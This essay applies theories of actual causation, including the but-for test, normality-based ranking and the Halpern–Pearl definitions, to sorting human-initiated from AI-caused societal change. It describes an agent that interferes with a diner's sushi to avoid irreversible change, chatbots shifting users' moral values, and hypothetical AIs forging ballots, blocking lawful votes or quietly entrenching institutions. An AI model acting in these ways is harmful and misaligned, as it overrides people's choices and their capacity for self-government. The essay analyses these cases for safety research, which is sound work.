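# Telling Human-Initiated from AI-Caused Societal Change with Theories of Actual Causation

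## The sorting problem and the models used to state it

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and another that it brought about, such as a spark and the fire it started. Philosophers and computer scientists have spent decades trying to define it exactly, and courts rely on some version of it when they decide who must pay for a loss. It also bears on a problem in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Suppose that developers ask a powerful AI to keep humanity's options open while leaving people free to change their society. Laws, customs and institutions will keep changing, some because people chose the change (human-initiated change) and others because the AI brought it about (AI-caused change). To follow its instructions, the AI must leave the first kind of change alone and avoid causing the second, so it must solve the sorting problem of telling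 the two apart.

### Why the line matters

An AI that tried to avoid the sorting by preserving everything would have a reason to block changes that people make. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this problem on a small scale. The paper studies how to discourage an AI agent from doing needless damage to its surroundings while it carries out a task. In one method, the agent receives r − β·d at every step, where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline state, and β sets how heavily that deviation counts. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent is penalized for every irreversible change, including those that people cause. In one test world, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. The agent can reach its goal in the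 same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. But once the diner eats, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. An AI that measured a whole society against its starting state would have the same reason to obstruct a referendum.

The alternatives that Krakovna and colleagues tested compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The diner eats in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. This comparison is already a rough theory of causation. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced game-like worlds for measuring side effects, acknowledged that a full account of an agent's effects, including its interactions with other agents, needs theories of causality and moral responsibility. It treated those theories as out of scope and used a heuristic instead.

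The opposite shortcut, accepting whatever people appear to choose, fails if the AI has shaped how they choose. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that what people learn, practise and rely on now depends partly on the AI systems around them, so the people who encounter each new system have already been partly shaped by earlier ones. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that AI may keep "the outward signs of choice" while weakening the capacity to choose.

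*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) adds experimental evidence to these arguments. It compared participants steered towards stricter moral judgments, participants steered towards more lenient ones, and a control group. The shifts were still present 14 days later. That is a short time compared with how long a constitution lasts, but it is long enough to cover a vote on one. An AI that treated the participants' later votes simply as the will of the people might be overlooking its own influence on those votes.

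Developers already write instructions that presuppose an answer to the sorting problem. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, asks Claude to preserve the structures that support self-government and people's ability to think for themselves. Its main concern is that Claude not actively take part in undermining them. That duty requires an account of what counts as taking part, and Anthropic grants that separating manipulation from respectful influence "can get ethically complicated".

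*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can disempower people, draws such a line within single conversations. It includes criteria for deciding whether an AI has distorted a user's values. A user who reflects on the AI's view, takes it in thoughtfully and feels that the result is authentically theirs has learned something, even if their position changed. A distortion must be "attributable to the AI's influence within this interaction". A careful reader can often judge this from one user's transcript, but there is no equivalent record of a societal change such as a country changing its constitution.

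### Who started it, what caused it, who answers for it

In 2023 Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. According to the Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner (2023), he put the text before his 35 colleagues without changing it or telling them where it came from. The council passed the ordinance unanimously.

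Rosário started this change, since he had the aim and made the request. Its causes arguably include his request, the chatbot's text and the councillors' votes. His silence is also a candidate, because by his own account the proposal would never have reached a vote had he revealed its origin. (The Independent printed his defence that it would have been unfair to residents to risk losing the measure merely because an AI wrote it.) It is less clear that the AI's authorship made any difference to the law, because Rosário could presumably have drafted something similar himself. The council, and Rosário in particular, is accountable for the ordinance, since voters can remove its members but not a chatbot.

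Who is accountable for a change depends on what caused it, but the two questions are different. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) calls causality a prerequisite for accountability and collects several definitions that require more. One requires an agent to explain and justify its decisions to someone who has the right to sanction it for failing to do so. Another, which managers use to assign roles, lets many people share the work on a task but makes exactly one person accountable for it. An institution can therefore set by rule who is accountable. Roberta Metsola, president of the European Parliament, did so when she told members that they remain personally responsible for every legislative decision even if AI helps to draft amendments (Kitson, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, 2026). A week later, the Parliament resolved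 by 405 votes to 133 that AI should not replace human political responsibility (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). Neither statement helps determine what caused a law, because a member may be fully accountable for a law that would not exist without an AI.

Cases like Porto Alegre are probably no longer rare. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) cites preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union in which 88% of parliaments report using AI. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey et al., 2026) uses a classifier trained to recognise AI-written passages and reports that undisclosed use rose steadily in the British and Swedish parliaments from 2022. Such a classifier identifies whether AI wrote a paragraph, but not whether the paragraph changed anyone's vote.

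The names of the two classes can mislead. "Human-initiated" seems to describe who started a change, while "AI-caused" describes what caused it, so a single change could be both. For example, a person may ask for a plan, and an AI may then persuade a nation to adopt it. Knowing who started a change is therefore not enough to classify it, and the classification depends mostly on causation.

### Particular events and general laws

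Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes general causal laws, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims of actual causation, such as the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused him to get cancer last year. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, writes that claims of actual causation relate particular events, depend on what actually happened, are usually made afterwards, and matter for moral responsibility and legal liability.

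The sorting problem requires claims about particular cases. The chatbot experiment supports a general law, that brief conversations can shift moral judgments, but it doesn't establish whether any given voter's opinion came from a chatbot. The law could hold even if a certain parliament had made up its mind before any AI gave advice, and an AI that is hardly ever persuasive might still have swung one close vote. Narrowing the general claim doesn't always yield the particular one either. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) considers general causal effects restricted to a specific outcome in a specific observed situation, and finds that even these differ irreconcilably, if subtly, from what theories of actual causation address.

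### A model with three variables

Most current theories of actual causation use structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, which fixes its value from the values of others. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model; endogenous variables get theirs from the equations. Halpern's forest fire has three endogenous variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: L for a lightning strike, MD for an arsonist dropping a match, and FF for the forest burning down. Let two exogenous variables, U₁ and U₂, stand for the weather and for the arsonist's state of mind, and suppose that the forest burns only if it gets both the lightning and the match. The equations are:

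- L = U₁
- MD = U₂
- FF = 1 if L = 1 and MD = 1; otherwise FF = 0

The equals sign works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. The third equation makes the fire depend on the match and can't be rearranged to make the match depend on the fire. The model must also be acyclic, meaning that no variable influences itself through other variables. Once the exogenous variables have values (Halpern calls such a setting a context), solving the equations in order gives exactly one answer. With U₁ = U₂ = 1, lightning strikes, the match drops and the forest burns.

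To find out what would have happened without the match, we keep the context fixed and replace the equation for MD with MD = 0. This replacement is called an intervention. Solving the equations again gives L = 1, MD = 0 and FF = 0, so there would have been no fire without the match. An intervention can affect only variables downstream of the one it sets. Setting FF to 0, as if a cloudburst had put the fire out, leaves L and MD unchanged.

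The answer depends on the equations as well as on which variables influence which. If either lightning or the match alone would have been enough to start the fire, the third equation would have "or" instead of "and". A diagram of the model would show the same arrows, but the same intervention would leave the forest burning.

A recent statement of the formalism, *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), attaches probabilities to the exogenous variables, which is useful when the context is uncertain. It also points out that only a variable's taking a specific value can be a cause. In the sorting problem, this means that an AI's recommending a certain plan on a certain day can be the cause of a constitutional change, but "the AI" itself cannot.

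Societies are hard to represent in acyclic models because people and AI systems influence each other. The usual solution is to use a separate variable for each quantity at each time, so that public opinion this year affects an AI's advice next year, which affects public opinion the year after.

### The council of eleven

We use one invented example throughout. A constitutional council of eleven members is considering whether to replace elections with selection by lot, which would fill public offices with citizens drawn at random. An AI has recommended the plan. Adopting it requires a simple majority of six votes, and the council votes 11–0 in favour. Four members would have voted for the plan anyway, and the other seven vote for it only because of the AI's recommendation.

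Let A = 1 if the AI recommends the plan and 0 if it stays silent. Let V₁ to V₁₁ be the members' votes, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let P = 1 if the plan passes. The exogenous variable U_A stands for whatever led the AI to make its recommendation, and U₁ to U₄ stand for the settled convictions of the first four members. The equations are:

- A = U_A
- Vᵢ = Uᵢ, for members 1 to 4
- Vᵢ = A, for members 5 to 11
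- P = 1 if V₁ + V₂ + … + V₁₁ ≥ 6; otherwise P = 0

In the actual context every exogenous variable equals 1. The equations then give A = 1, eleven yes votes and P = 1, which matches the story.

They also include several modeling choices that the story did not require. The members do not influence one another, and the plan is up for a vote whether or not the AI speaks. The alternative to the recommendation, called the contrast, is silence. A would need a third value to represent the AI arguing for keeping elections. P records whether the plan passed but not the margin, so causes of the plan's passing may differ from causes of its passing unanimously. Vᵢ = A represents that a member's vote depends on the recommendation but not how, so it covers both a member who studied the AI's reasons for a month and was convinced and one who votes however the AI suggests.

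### What a successful test would have to do

To be useful, a test for sorting changes would first have to classify the clear cases correctly. If citizens campaign for selection by lot and win a vote with no AI involvement, the change is human-initiated. If an AI forges the ballots, the change is AI-caused. Theorists hold definitions of actual causation to much the same standard. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) accepts that its new definition must give defensible verdicts across the enormous variety of examples in the literature. Agreement with examples is also about as much as anyone can offer in support of a definition. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and that the most one can hope to show is that it is useful.

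Mixed cases, such as the council, are harder to sort. The AI had no part in four of the council's votes and fully accounts for seven. A test might put such a case in one class, with a reason, or return a score between 0 and 1. It must cover mixed cases, because they will make up a good share of political change once most parliaments use AI.

Finally, the verdict must not depend on arbitrary modelling choices. Hitchcock's two basic conditions for an adequate model are that it yields the events that actually occurred and implies only true counterfactuals. Models that meet both conditions can still lead to different verdicts about causes. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026), which concerns the diagrams engineers use to trace a breakdown to faulty parts, compares two logically equivalent models of a doorbell. One has an extra variable that is true exactly when two of the others both hold.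 Under an early version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, a certain fault is an actual cause in the smaller model but not in the larger one. A modeller could add a similar variable to the council model, say one that equals 1 when all seven persuadable members vote yes. This would change nothing about the vote itself, so if it changed whether the AI's recommendation counted as a cause, the test's result would depend on notation. Comparing the recommendation with contrary advice instead of silence may fairly change the verdict, because that is a different question about the same vote.

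## The but-for test

The simplest test of actual causation asks whether the outcome would have happened anyway. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Halpern states the test for structural causal models in two conditions. The event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ, in a given model and context, if:

- X = x and φ both actually happen, and
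- X has some other possible value x′ such that φ does not happen when an intervention sets X to x′.

When a fire needs both the lightning and the match, for instance, each of them is a but-for cause of the fire.

The idea behind the but-for test goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote of causes in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Courts apply the test in tort cases, in which someone seeks compensation for a harm. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call it perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort law. Robertson (2009), in *Three Arguable Mistakes*, reports that lawyers favour it because it matches the intuitive idea of a cause, and that some think any weaker standard would impose liability without causation. The person suing normally has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not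 have happened without the defendant's conduct.

The philosopher David Lewis built a general theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains, he judged claims about what would have happened by comparing how similar possible worlds are to the actual one. Roughly, a plan would have failed without the AI's advice if it fails in the worlds that lack the advice but otherwise resemble ours most closely. Structural causal models use interventions, rather than similarity between worlds, to evaluate such claims.

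Lewis also counted chains of dependence as causation, so if d depends on c, and e depends on d, then c causes e, even if e would have happened without c. Hitchcock gives a counterexample in which Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy jumps in to block it. The block depends on the throw, and the window's staying intact depends on the block, so Lewis's theory makes the throw a cause of the window's staying intact. Similarly, an AI that proposed abolishing elections, and so provoked a campaign that saved them, would count as a cause of their survival. The plain but-for test avoids this result, because the elections would have survived without the proposal.

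### Running the test on the council

To test the AI's recommendation to the council of eleven, we set A = 0. The seven persuadable members now vote no, and the plan fails 4–7. The recommendation is therefore a but-for cause of the plan's passing.

The council's approval also passes the test. No single vote does, because the other ten yes votes would still be enough to approve the plan, but the council acted as a body, so we can give its decision its own variable. Let C = 1 if at least six members vote yes, and let P now record whether the plan takes effect, so that P = C. If we set C = 0, the AI still recommends the plan, but the council rejects it and elections continue. Under this test, both the AI and the council caused the change, so it falls in neither class.

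The but-for test also leaves out the people with the best claim to have chosen the plan, members 1 to 4, who reached their view without the AI. If all four had voted no, the seven persuadable members would still have passed it 7–4, so the four are not a but-for cause of the change, even as a group.

Simple rules based on the but-for test can misclassify changes that depend on both human and AI acts. If a change were AI-caused whenever any act of an AI was a but-for cause of it, a reform would be AI-caused even if the AI had only corrected the date on the meeting notice, as long as nobody would have come otherwise. The opposite rule would make a change human-initiated whenever it had a human but-for cause. A vote decided by ballots an AI forged would then count as human-initiated, because there would have been no ballots to forge if people had not called the vote.

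Courts can accept a test that gives long lists of causes because causation is only one part of liability. Someone suing for negligence must also show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it. That requirement rules out the defendant's grandparents, even though the harm would not have happened without them. Sorting human-initiated from AI-caused change involves no second requirement that would shorten the list.

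### Choosing the contrast

The 4–7 result depends on the assumption that the AI would otherwise have stayed silent. Suppose it could also have recommended keeping elections and adding term limits. The seven persuadable members follow whatever the AI recommends, and the other four will vote only for selection by lot.

| Contrast with what happened | Vote on selection by lot | What depended on the actual recommendation? |
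|---|---|---|
| The AI stays silent | Fails 4–7 | The plan's passing, and any change at all |
| The AI recommends term limits | Fails 4–7 (term limits pass 7–4) | Which change the council made, but not that it made one |
| A different AI advises the council and recommends the same plan | Passes 11–0 | Nothing |

If AI systems from rival companies tend to give the same advice, each company can truthfully claim that choosing its system made no difference. Yet the council would have kept elections if none of the systems had given any advice.

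The term-limits case shows that the outcome also needs a contrast. Some philosophers build both contrasts into the causal claim. *Contrastive Causation* (2015), a set of lecture slides, gives their formula as "C rather than C* causes E rather than E*", where E* would have happened if C* had. By this formula, the AI's recommendation of selection by lot rather than term limits caused the council to adopt selection by lot rather than term limits, but it did not cause the council to change the constitution rather than keep it.

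This makes the claims precise but doesn't settle which of them matters for sorting. According to the slides, contrasts help only if we can say which ones are admissible, and that depends on the context of the claim. In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer gives the example of a car accident that an engineer attributes to the poor road and a detective to the drunk driver. Both statements are acceptable because they are asking different questions. Likewise, a developer choosing between two models may want to compare this AI with another, while a citizen who doubts that any AI should advise on constitutions will compare it with no AI advice.

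Halpern's formal definition is easy to satisfy because it requires only that *some* alternative value would have prevented the outcome. Suppose eight members had favoured the plan from the start, so that it would have passed 8–3 without any advice, but the AI could have persuaded five of them to support elections instead. The AI's recommendation of the plan then counts as a but-for cause of its passing, even though the plan didn't need it. More generally, if an AI could have defeated a popular proposal by arguing against it, the AI's endorsement counts as a cause of the proposal's passing.

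We could fix one contrast in advance, most naturally silence, much as penalties on an AI's side effects often use a baseline of inaction. But if the council has asked for the AI's opinion, silence means refusing to answer, and members may read something into a refusal. The model itself also depends on which alternatives we include. McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities. The equation Vᵢ = A holds if the only possibilities are that the AI stays silent or makes the case it actually made. If we add a half-hearted recommendation that would have persuaded only one of the seven, the equation no longer holds for the other six.

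### Changes that an AI lets pass

Even a fixed contrast of silence does not help when the AI in fact did nothing. The citizens' campaign for selection by lot succeeded without an AI's help, but suppose an AI could have blocked the result, perhaps because it runs the systems that publish and enforce the law. Let K = 1 if the campaign wins, B = 1 if the AI blocks the change, and P = K × (1 − B), so that P = 1 if the change happens. In fact K = 1 and B = 0, so P = 1. Setting B = 1 gives P = 0, so the AI's failure to block the change is a but-for cause of it. The same is true of every change the AI could have stopped, so an AI able to stop almost any change is a but-for cause of nearly everything people do to their society. Fewer changes count as theirs alone as the AI becomes more powerful.

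Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of causation by omission. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, illustrates it with a houseplant. Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. The plant would have lived if either man had watered it, yet by common sense, only Barry's omission caused its death. McGrath concludes that it seems either omissions are never causes or far more of them are causes than anyone believes. Baltimore (2011), in *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation*, reports that Peter Menzies called the general complaint that Lewis's theory admits too many causes "the problem of profligate causation".

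Lewis accepted these extra causes of the plant's death, including Carlos's omission, but thought they were usually too irrelevant to mention. McGrath objects that people do more than leave Carlos unmentioned. If asked, Alice would sincerely deny that he had anything to do with the death. Helen Beebee instead argued that omissions only explain events, without causing them. But if Barry's omission explains the death because his watering would have prevented it, then Carlos's omission explains it too.

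An omission can cause an outcome even when someone else was more likely to have prevented it. McGrath gives the example of Larry, a habitual liar who promises to water plants because he enjoys seeing them die. Larry was unlikely to water this one, and a kind neighbour who nearly walked past the window was far more likely to save it, but Larry's omission is still a cause of its death. Likelihood therefore does not determine which omissions are causes. Neither does moral duty, since an alarm clock that fails to ring can cause someone to be late, and clocks have no duties.

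Her own proposal relies on what is normal, in a broad sense that covers promises, the proper working of clocks and hearts, and plain regularities. An omission causes an event if the missing act would have been a normal way of preventing it, by some standard actually in force. Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, makes the same point with the example of Jeff Bezos, who would be a markedly abnormal person to save your plants. The AI in the citizens' campaign resembles Bezos in that it had ample means to intervene, but most people would think it inappropriate for it to do so.

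### Normality as a filter

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, makes this idea formal. In one of his examples, a hospital has 100 doctors and has assigned only doctor 1 to a patient called Billy. Doctor 1 forgets to treat him and Billy stays ill. Billy would have recovered if any of the 100 had treated him, so the but-for test finds 100 causes. Halpern gives each possible world a rank, with higher ranks for less normal worlds:

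- Rank 0: no doctor has Billy's case, and nobody treats him.
- Rank 1: one doctor has the case and treats him.
- Rank 2: one doctor has the case, and nobody treats him.
- Rank 3: one doctor has the case, and a different doctor treats him.

To show that an event is a cause, we may now use only worlds that are at least as normal as the actual one, which has rank 2. The world in which doctor 1 treats Billy has rank 1, so doctor 1's omission is a cause. The world in which doctor 2 treats him has rank 3, so we can't use it, and doctor 2's omission no longer counts as a cause. The same is true of the other 98 doctors' omissions.

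Halpern and Hitchcock develop the method further by allowing that some worlds can't be compared in normality. They also grade causes by how normal their best witnesses are, where a witness is a world that shows an outcome's dependence on a cause. This grading explains why people name the match, not the oxygen, as the cause of a fire. A world without the match is quite ordinary, while a world without oxygen is very strange. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the oxygen would count as a cause too.

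The method gives the verdict we want for the citizens' campaign, which is that the change is human-initiated. The witness for the campaign is a world in which the citizens don't win, the AI doesn't block anything and nothing changes. This world is at least as normal as the actual one, so the campaign is a cause. The witness for the AI's omission is a world in which the citizens win and the AI overrules them. If we regard overruling a lawful vote as abnormal, this world is less normal than the actual one, so the omission is not a cause.

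Considering normality can also give us reason to discount remote influences. In an Irish case of 1877, a lit match set fire to a cask of rum and burned a ship. Halpern and Hitchcock recount that the loss ruined an insurance executive, who killed himself, and that the court refused to treat negligently lighting the match as a cause of his death. In their model, the death depends on the match only if there is rum nearby, more fuel near the rum, a policy with Lloyd's and an unstable executive, all of which are unusual. The death depends on the financial loss as long as the executive is unstable, so the loss is the better cause. Likewise, an AI's offhand answer that led to a new constitution through thirty years of coincidences would be a poor cause of it.

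Some philosophers object that using norms to pick out causes confuses causes with the causes worth mentioning. John Stuart Mill held that we have no right to call one necessary condition the cause and the rest mere conditions, and Lewis called the practice "invidious discrimination". Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations already capture what is objective. In their view, judgments of actual causation have a narrower purpose, perhaps to identify what someone should correct, and norms belong in them. This suits a developer who wants to know whether to correct an AI, but it makes the sorting only as secure as the norms.

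### What is normal for an AI?

The verdict on the citizens' campaign relied on the premise that an AI should not overrule a lawful vote. People who want AI to guard against disastrous reforms would reject that premise. They would see the AI as doctor 1 and humanity as its patient, and would count the AI's failure to block such a reform as a cause of the disaster. Halpern and Hitchcock consider it a strength that two people can share a causal model but disagree about causes because they rank its worlds differently. They add that people can defend or criticise a ranking on rational grounds, as lawyers do in court. This flexibility is a serious drawback for the sorting problem, because the two sides would have to agree on what an AI is for before they could agree on what it had caused.

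Halpern and Hitchcock point out that their method needs norms we can identify before judging causation. A departmental rule about who may take pens is suitable, but "don't cause problems" is not, since we can't tell whether anyone has broken it until we know what they caused. An instruction telling an AI to avoid causing societal change has the same defect. If it is the only norm that applies to the AI, the definition of AI-caused change is circular.

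What counts as normal also changes over time, and this affects what counts as a cause. When AI advice to a council is rare, a world without it is at least as normal as the actual one, so the recommendation counts as a cause. After an AI has advised on every bill for twenty years, the witness in which it stays silent would be less normal than the actual world. The recommendation would then stop counting as a cause and become a background condition, like oxygen in a fire, even though seven of the eleven votes still depended on it. The same change in norms would make omissions more likely to count as causes. McGrath describes a man who hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant. His habit sets a standard, so when he forgets, his omission is a cause of the plant's death. Likewise, an AI that had vetted every bill for twenty years might become a cause of any bad law that it once failed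 to vet.

A firm moral or legal norm, such as a rule that constitutional advice from an AI is always exceptional, could in principle resist this drift. However, Halpern and Hitchcock warn that people easily come to see what is common as right. Less than a century ago, for example, schools often forced left-handed children to write with their right hands.

People are also biased against rule-breakers when they judge causes. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told participants about a receptionist who keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. An assistant and Professor Smith each take one, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated the claim that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average and the same claim about the assistant −1.2, although both acts were equally necessary.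 In a later experiment, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose used a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, 4.05 to 2.51. When they changed the story so that the professor also had permission, his rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done nothing different.

Political reformers are often in the professor's position. Suppose a country gets a new constitution only because reformers held an unauthorised referendum and the government kept to its custom of refusing to negotiate. A world in which the reformers obey the rules is more normal than the actual one, while a world in which the government abandons its custom is less normal. The reformers therefore count as a cause and the government does not. If an AI routinely helps officials maintain existing institutions, a world in which it withholds that help is abnormal, so the help does not count as a cause of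 the institutions' survival. An AI could therefore entrench a constitution for generations without counting as a cause, which would defeat the aim of keeping humanity's options open.

The filter can fail even when nobody disputes the norms. Vaassen's counterexample is a revolver in which a catch, the sear, holds back the cocked hammer. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, and the gun fires because the sear no longer blocks the hammer. The sear is working normally, so a rule that counts only abnormal absences as causes omits a link between the trigger and the shot. McGrath's version handles this gun, because it would have been normal for the sear to prevent the shot. It fails for a double-action revolver, in which one pull both cocks and releases the hammer, so the sear could prevent the shot only by malfunctioning. An AI that blocks each new law until a minister signs it would work much like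 the sear. It is normal for the AI to stop blocking a law once the minister signs, but this is still a link between the signature and the law.

Blanchard (2021), in *Invariance and Causation by Absence*, treats it as an open empirical question how much people's judgments about absences are due to normality and how much to other factors, such as invariance. Invariance is roughly how well a dependence holds up when circumstances change.

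Developers or legislators could stop the drift by writing the norms down. They might rule that an AI should offer no constitutional advice unless asked and should never block a lawful vote. The normality test would then give stable verdicts in many cases, but those verdicts would depend mostly on the rule, and people would have to agree on the rule for reasons other than causation. No choice of norms fixes the but-for test's opposite fault of missing a cause whenever a backup would have produced the same outcome.

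## The Halpern–Pearl definitions and change that would have happened anyway

Suppose an AI proposes selection by lot and the change follows, but a human commission was about to make the same proposal and would have succeeded. The but-for test does not count the AI's proposal as a cause, because the change would have happened anyway. In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation that deals with such cases. It applies the but-for test under a contingency, a setting of other variables that we hold fixed during the test. Deciding which contingencies to allow proved hard, and the definition now has three versions.

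### The three versions

In every version, X can be one variable or several. The event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happen.
- AC2: φ depends on X, in a sense that differs from version to version.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

Halpern explains AC3 with the example of a fire caused by dropping a lit cigarette. Without AC3, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

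The original AC2 (2001) divides the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z. There must be alternative values x′ for X, and values w for W, such that:

- (a) φ does not happen when interventions set X = x′ and W = w, and
- (b) φ does happen when interventions set X = x and W = w, even if we also return any of the other variables in Z to their actual values.

Part (a) is the but-for test under the contingency W = w. Part (b) checks that X = x is enough to bring about φ under the same contingency.

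The updated AC2 (2005) keeps part (a) and makes part (b) stricter. The outcome must also happen if we set only some of the variables in W to their values in w and let the equations determine the rest.

The modified AC2 (2015) is Halpern's own and much simpler. It lets us hold the variables in W only at their actual values. X = x meets the condition if φ does not happen when we set X = x′ and hold W at those values. Part (b) becomes unnecessary because setting X = x with W at its actual values reproduces what happened. If several events together form a cause, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

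Halpern proves two results about the three versions. Any single event that is a but-for cause is a cause under all three, since we can leave W empty. Any event that is part of a cause under the modified version is also a cause under the other two. The first result limits how much these definitions can help with the sorting problem, because they can add causes that the but-for test misses but never remove one that it finds. For example, if a reform would not have happened without an AI correcting the date on a meeting notice, the correction still counts as a cause of the reform.

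### Fires and rocks

Suppose that either lightning or a dropped match is enough to burn the forest, so that FF = 1 if L = 1 or MD = 1. Lightning strikes and the arsonist also drops his match. This is overdetermination, in which two events occur and each would have been enough for the outcome, so neither is a but-for cause.

Under the original version, we can put MD in W and choose the contingency MD = 0. Without the match, the forest burns if lightning strikes and survives if it doesn't, so L = 1 is a cause. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, the match is also a cause. The updated version gives the same results. The modified version rules out the contingency MD = 0 because the arsonist did drop the match. With MD frozen at 1, the forest burns whether or not lightning strikes. Setting both L and MD to 0 prevents the fire, but changing only one does not, so the cause is the pair,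 and the lightning and the match are each only part of it.

If the forest needs both lightning and a match to burn, each is a but-for cause and so a cause under every version. The modified definition therefore distinguishes the two kinds of fire, while the earlier versions list the same causes for both.

The standard example of preemption, in which one event produces the outcome and stops a backup from doing so, has two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy and Billy both throw accurately. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Let ST and BT stand for the two throws, SH and BH for each rock hitting the intact bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering. The equations are:

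- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0; otherwise BH = 0
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1; otherwise BS = 0

Both children throw, so ST = BT = SH = BS = 1 and BH = 0. Suzy's throw isn't a but-for cause, because if ST = 0, Billy's rock hits and the bottle still shatters. The modified definition lets us freeze BH at its actual value of 0. If ST = 0 with BH frozen, neither rock hits and the bottle doesn't shatter, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because if BT = 0, the bottle still shatters whichever variables we freeze at their actual values.

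The earlier versions reach the same verdicts in more steps. For Suzy, we can use the contingency in which Billy doesn't throw. For Billy, the contingency in which Suzy doesn't throw satisfies part (a), since whether the bottle shatters then depends on him, but it fails part (b). Part (b) requires the bottle to shatter even if we return BH to its actual value of 0, and the bottle doesn't shatter when Suzy doesn't throw and Billy doesn't hit it.

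All of this depends on including the variables SH and BH. A model with only the two throws and the bottle has the same structure as the forest fire model, so it gives the two children's throws the same causal status.

### Why the definition changed

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found the case that prompted the 2005 update. A prisoner will die if B fires a gun that A has loaded or if C shoots him with his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death, because the death depends on it in the contingency where B shoots and C doesn't. A political equivalent would be an AI that drafts a constitutional plan nobody proposes, while the council adopts a different group's plan. The original definition would count the unused draft as a cause of the change. The updated definition would not, because if we remove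 the other group's plan and leave the members' behavior as it was, the AI's draft still isn't proposed and the change doesn't happen.

That update still counted some odd things as causes. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in his employer's coffee, but the assassin has changed his mind and there is no poison. The first two versions count the antidote as a cause of the employer's survival because they allow for the contingency in which the assassin goes ahead, and there the employer would die without it. By the same reasoning, an AI that guards a parliament against a coup nobody attempts would be a cause of the parliament's survival. Under the modified definition, the AI's guarding is not a cause by itself, but it is part of one, together with the absence of plotters.

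The first two versions give a stranger result for elections. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, they count A's 17 voters as causes of the victory and B's 2 as irrelevant. But if there was also a candidate C, who received no votes, they count B's two voters as causes of A's victory too. This is because eight of A's voters could have switched to C, making the count 9–2–8. If one of B's voters had then done the same, A would have tied with C instead of winning. Modified AC2 excludes this contingency because no one actually voted for C. A test for societal change has to handle votes with several options, so the modified version is the best suited of the three.

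The modified definition also improves on the but-for test in the case of the council of eleven. Under the but-for test, the four members who favoured selection by lot from the start were not causes of its adoption, even as a group. Under the modified definition, any six of the eleven yes votes together form a cause, because changing six votes defeats the plan and changing five does not. Each of the four is therefore part of several causes. The AI's recommendation is a cause by itself because it is a but-for cause.

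### Two plans before the council

In a simpler version of the example, the council adopts selection by lot whenever someone publishes a workable plan. Let A = 1 if the AI publishes one, H = 1 if a human commission does, and P = 1 if the council adopts selection by lot.

In case (a), the AI and the commission work independently and publish the same plan on the same day. The equation for adoption is P = 1 if A = 1 or H = 1, as in the forest fire that needs only one spark. Each publication is a cause of adoption under the original and updated definitions. Under the modified definition, the two publications together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

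In case (b), the commission has a draft ready but shelves it when the AI publishes first. Let D = 1 if the draft is ready. The equations are now:

- H = 1 if D = 1 and A = 0; otherwise H = 0
- P = 1 if A = 1 or H = 1; otherwise P = 0

The actual values are D = 1, A = 1, H = 0 and P = 1. If the AI had not published, the commission would have, and the council would have adopted the same plan, so the AI's publication is not a but-for cause. But the commission's not publishing, H = 0, plays the same role as Billy's miss. If we hold H at 0 and set A = 0, no plan reaches the council and P = 0. The AI's publication is therefore a cause under the modified definition and under the other two. The commission's draft is not a cause, or part of one, under any of the three.

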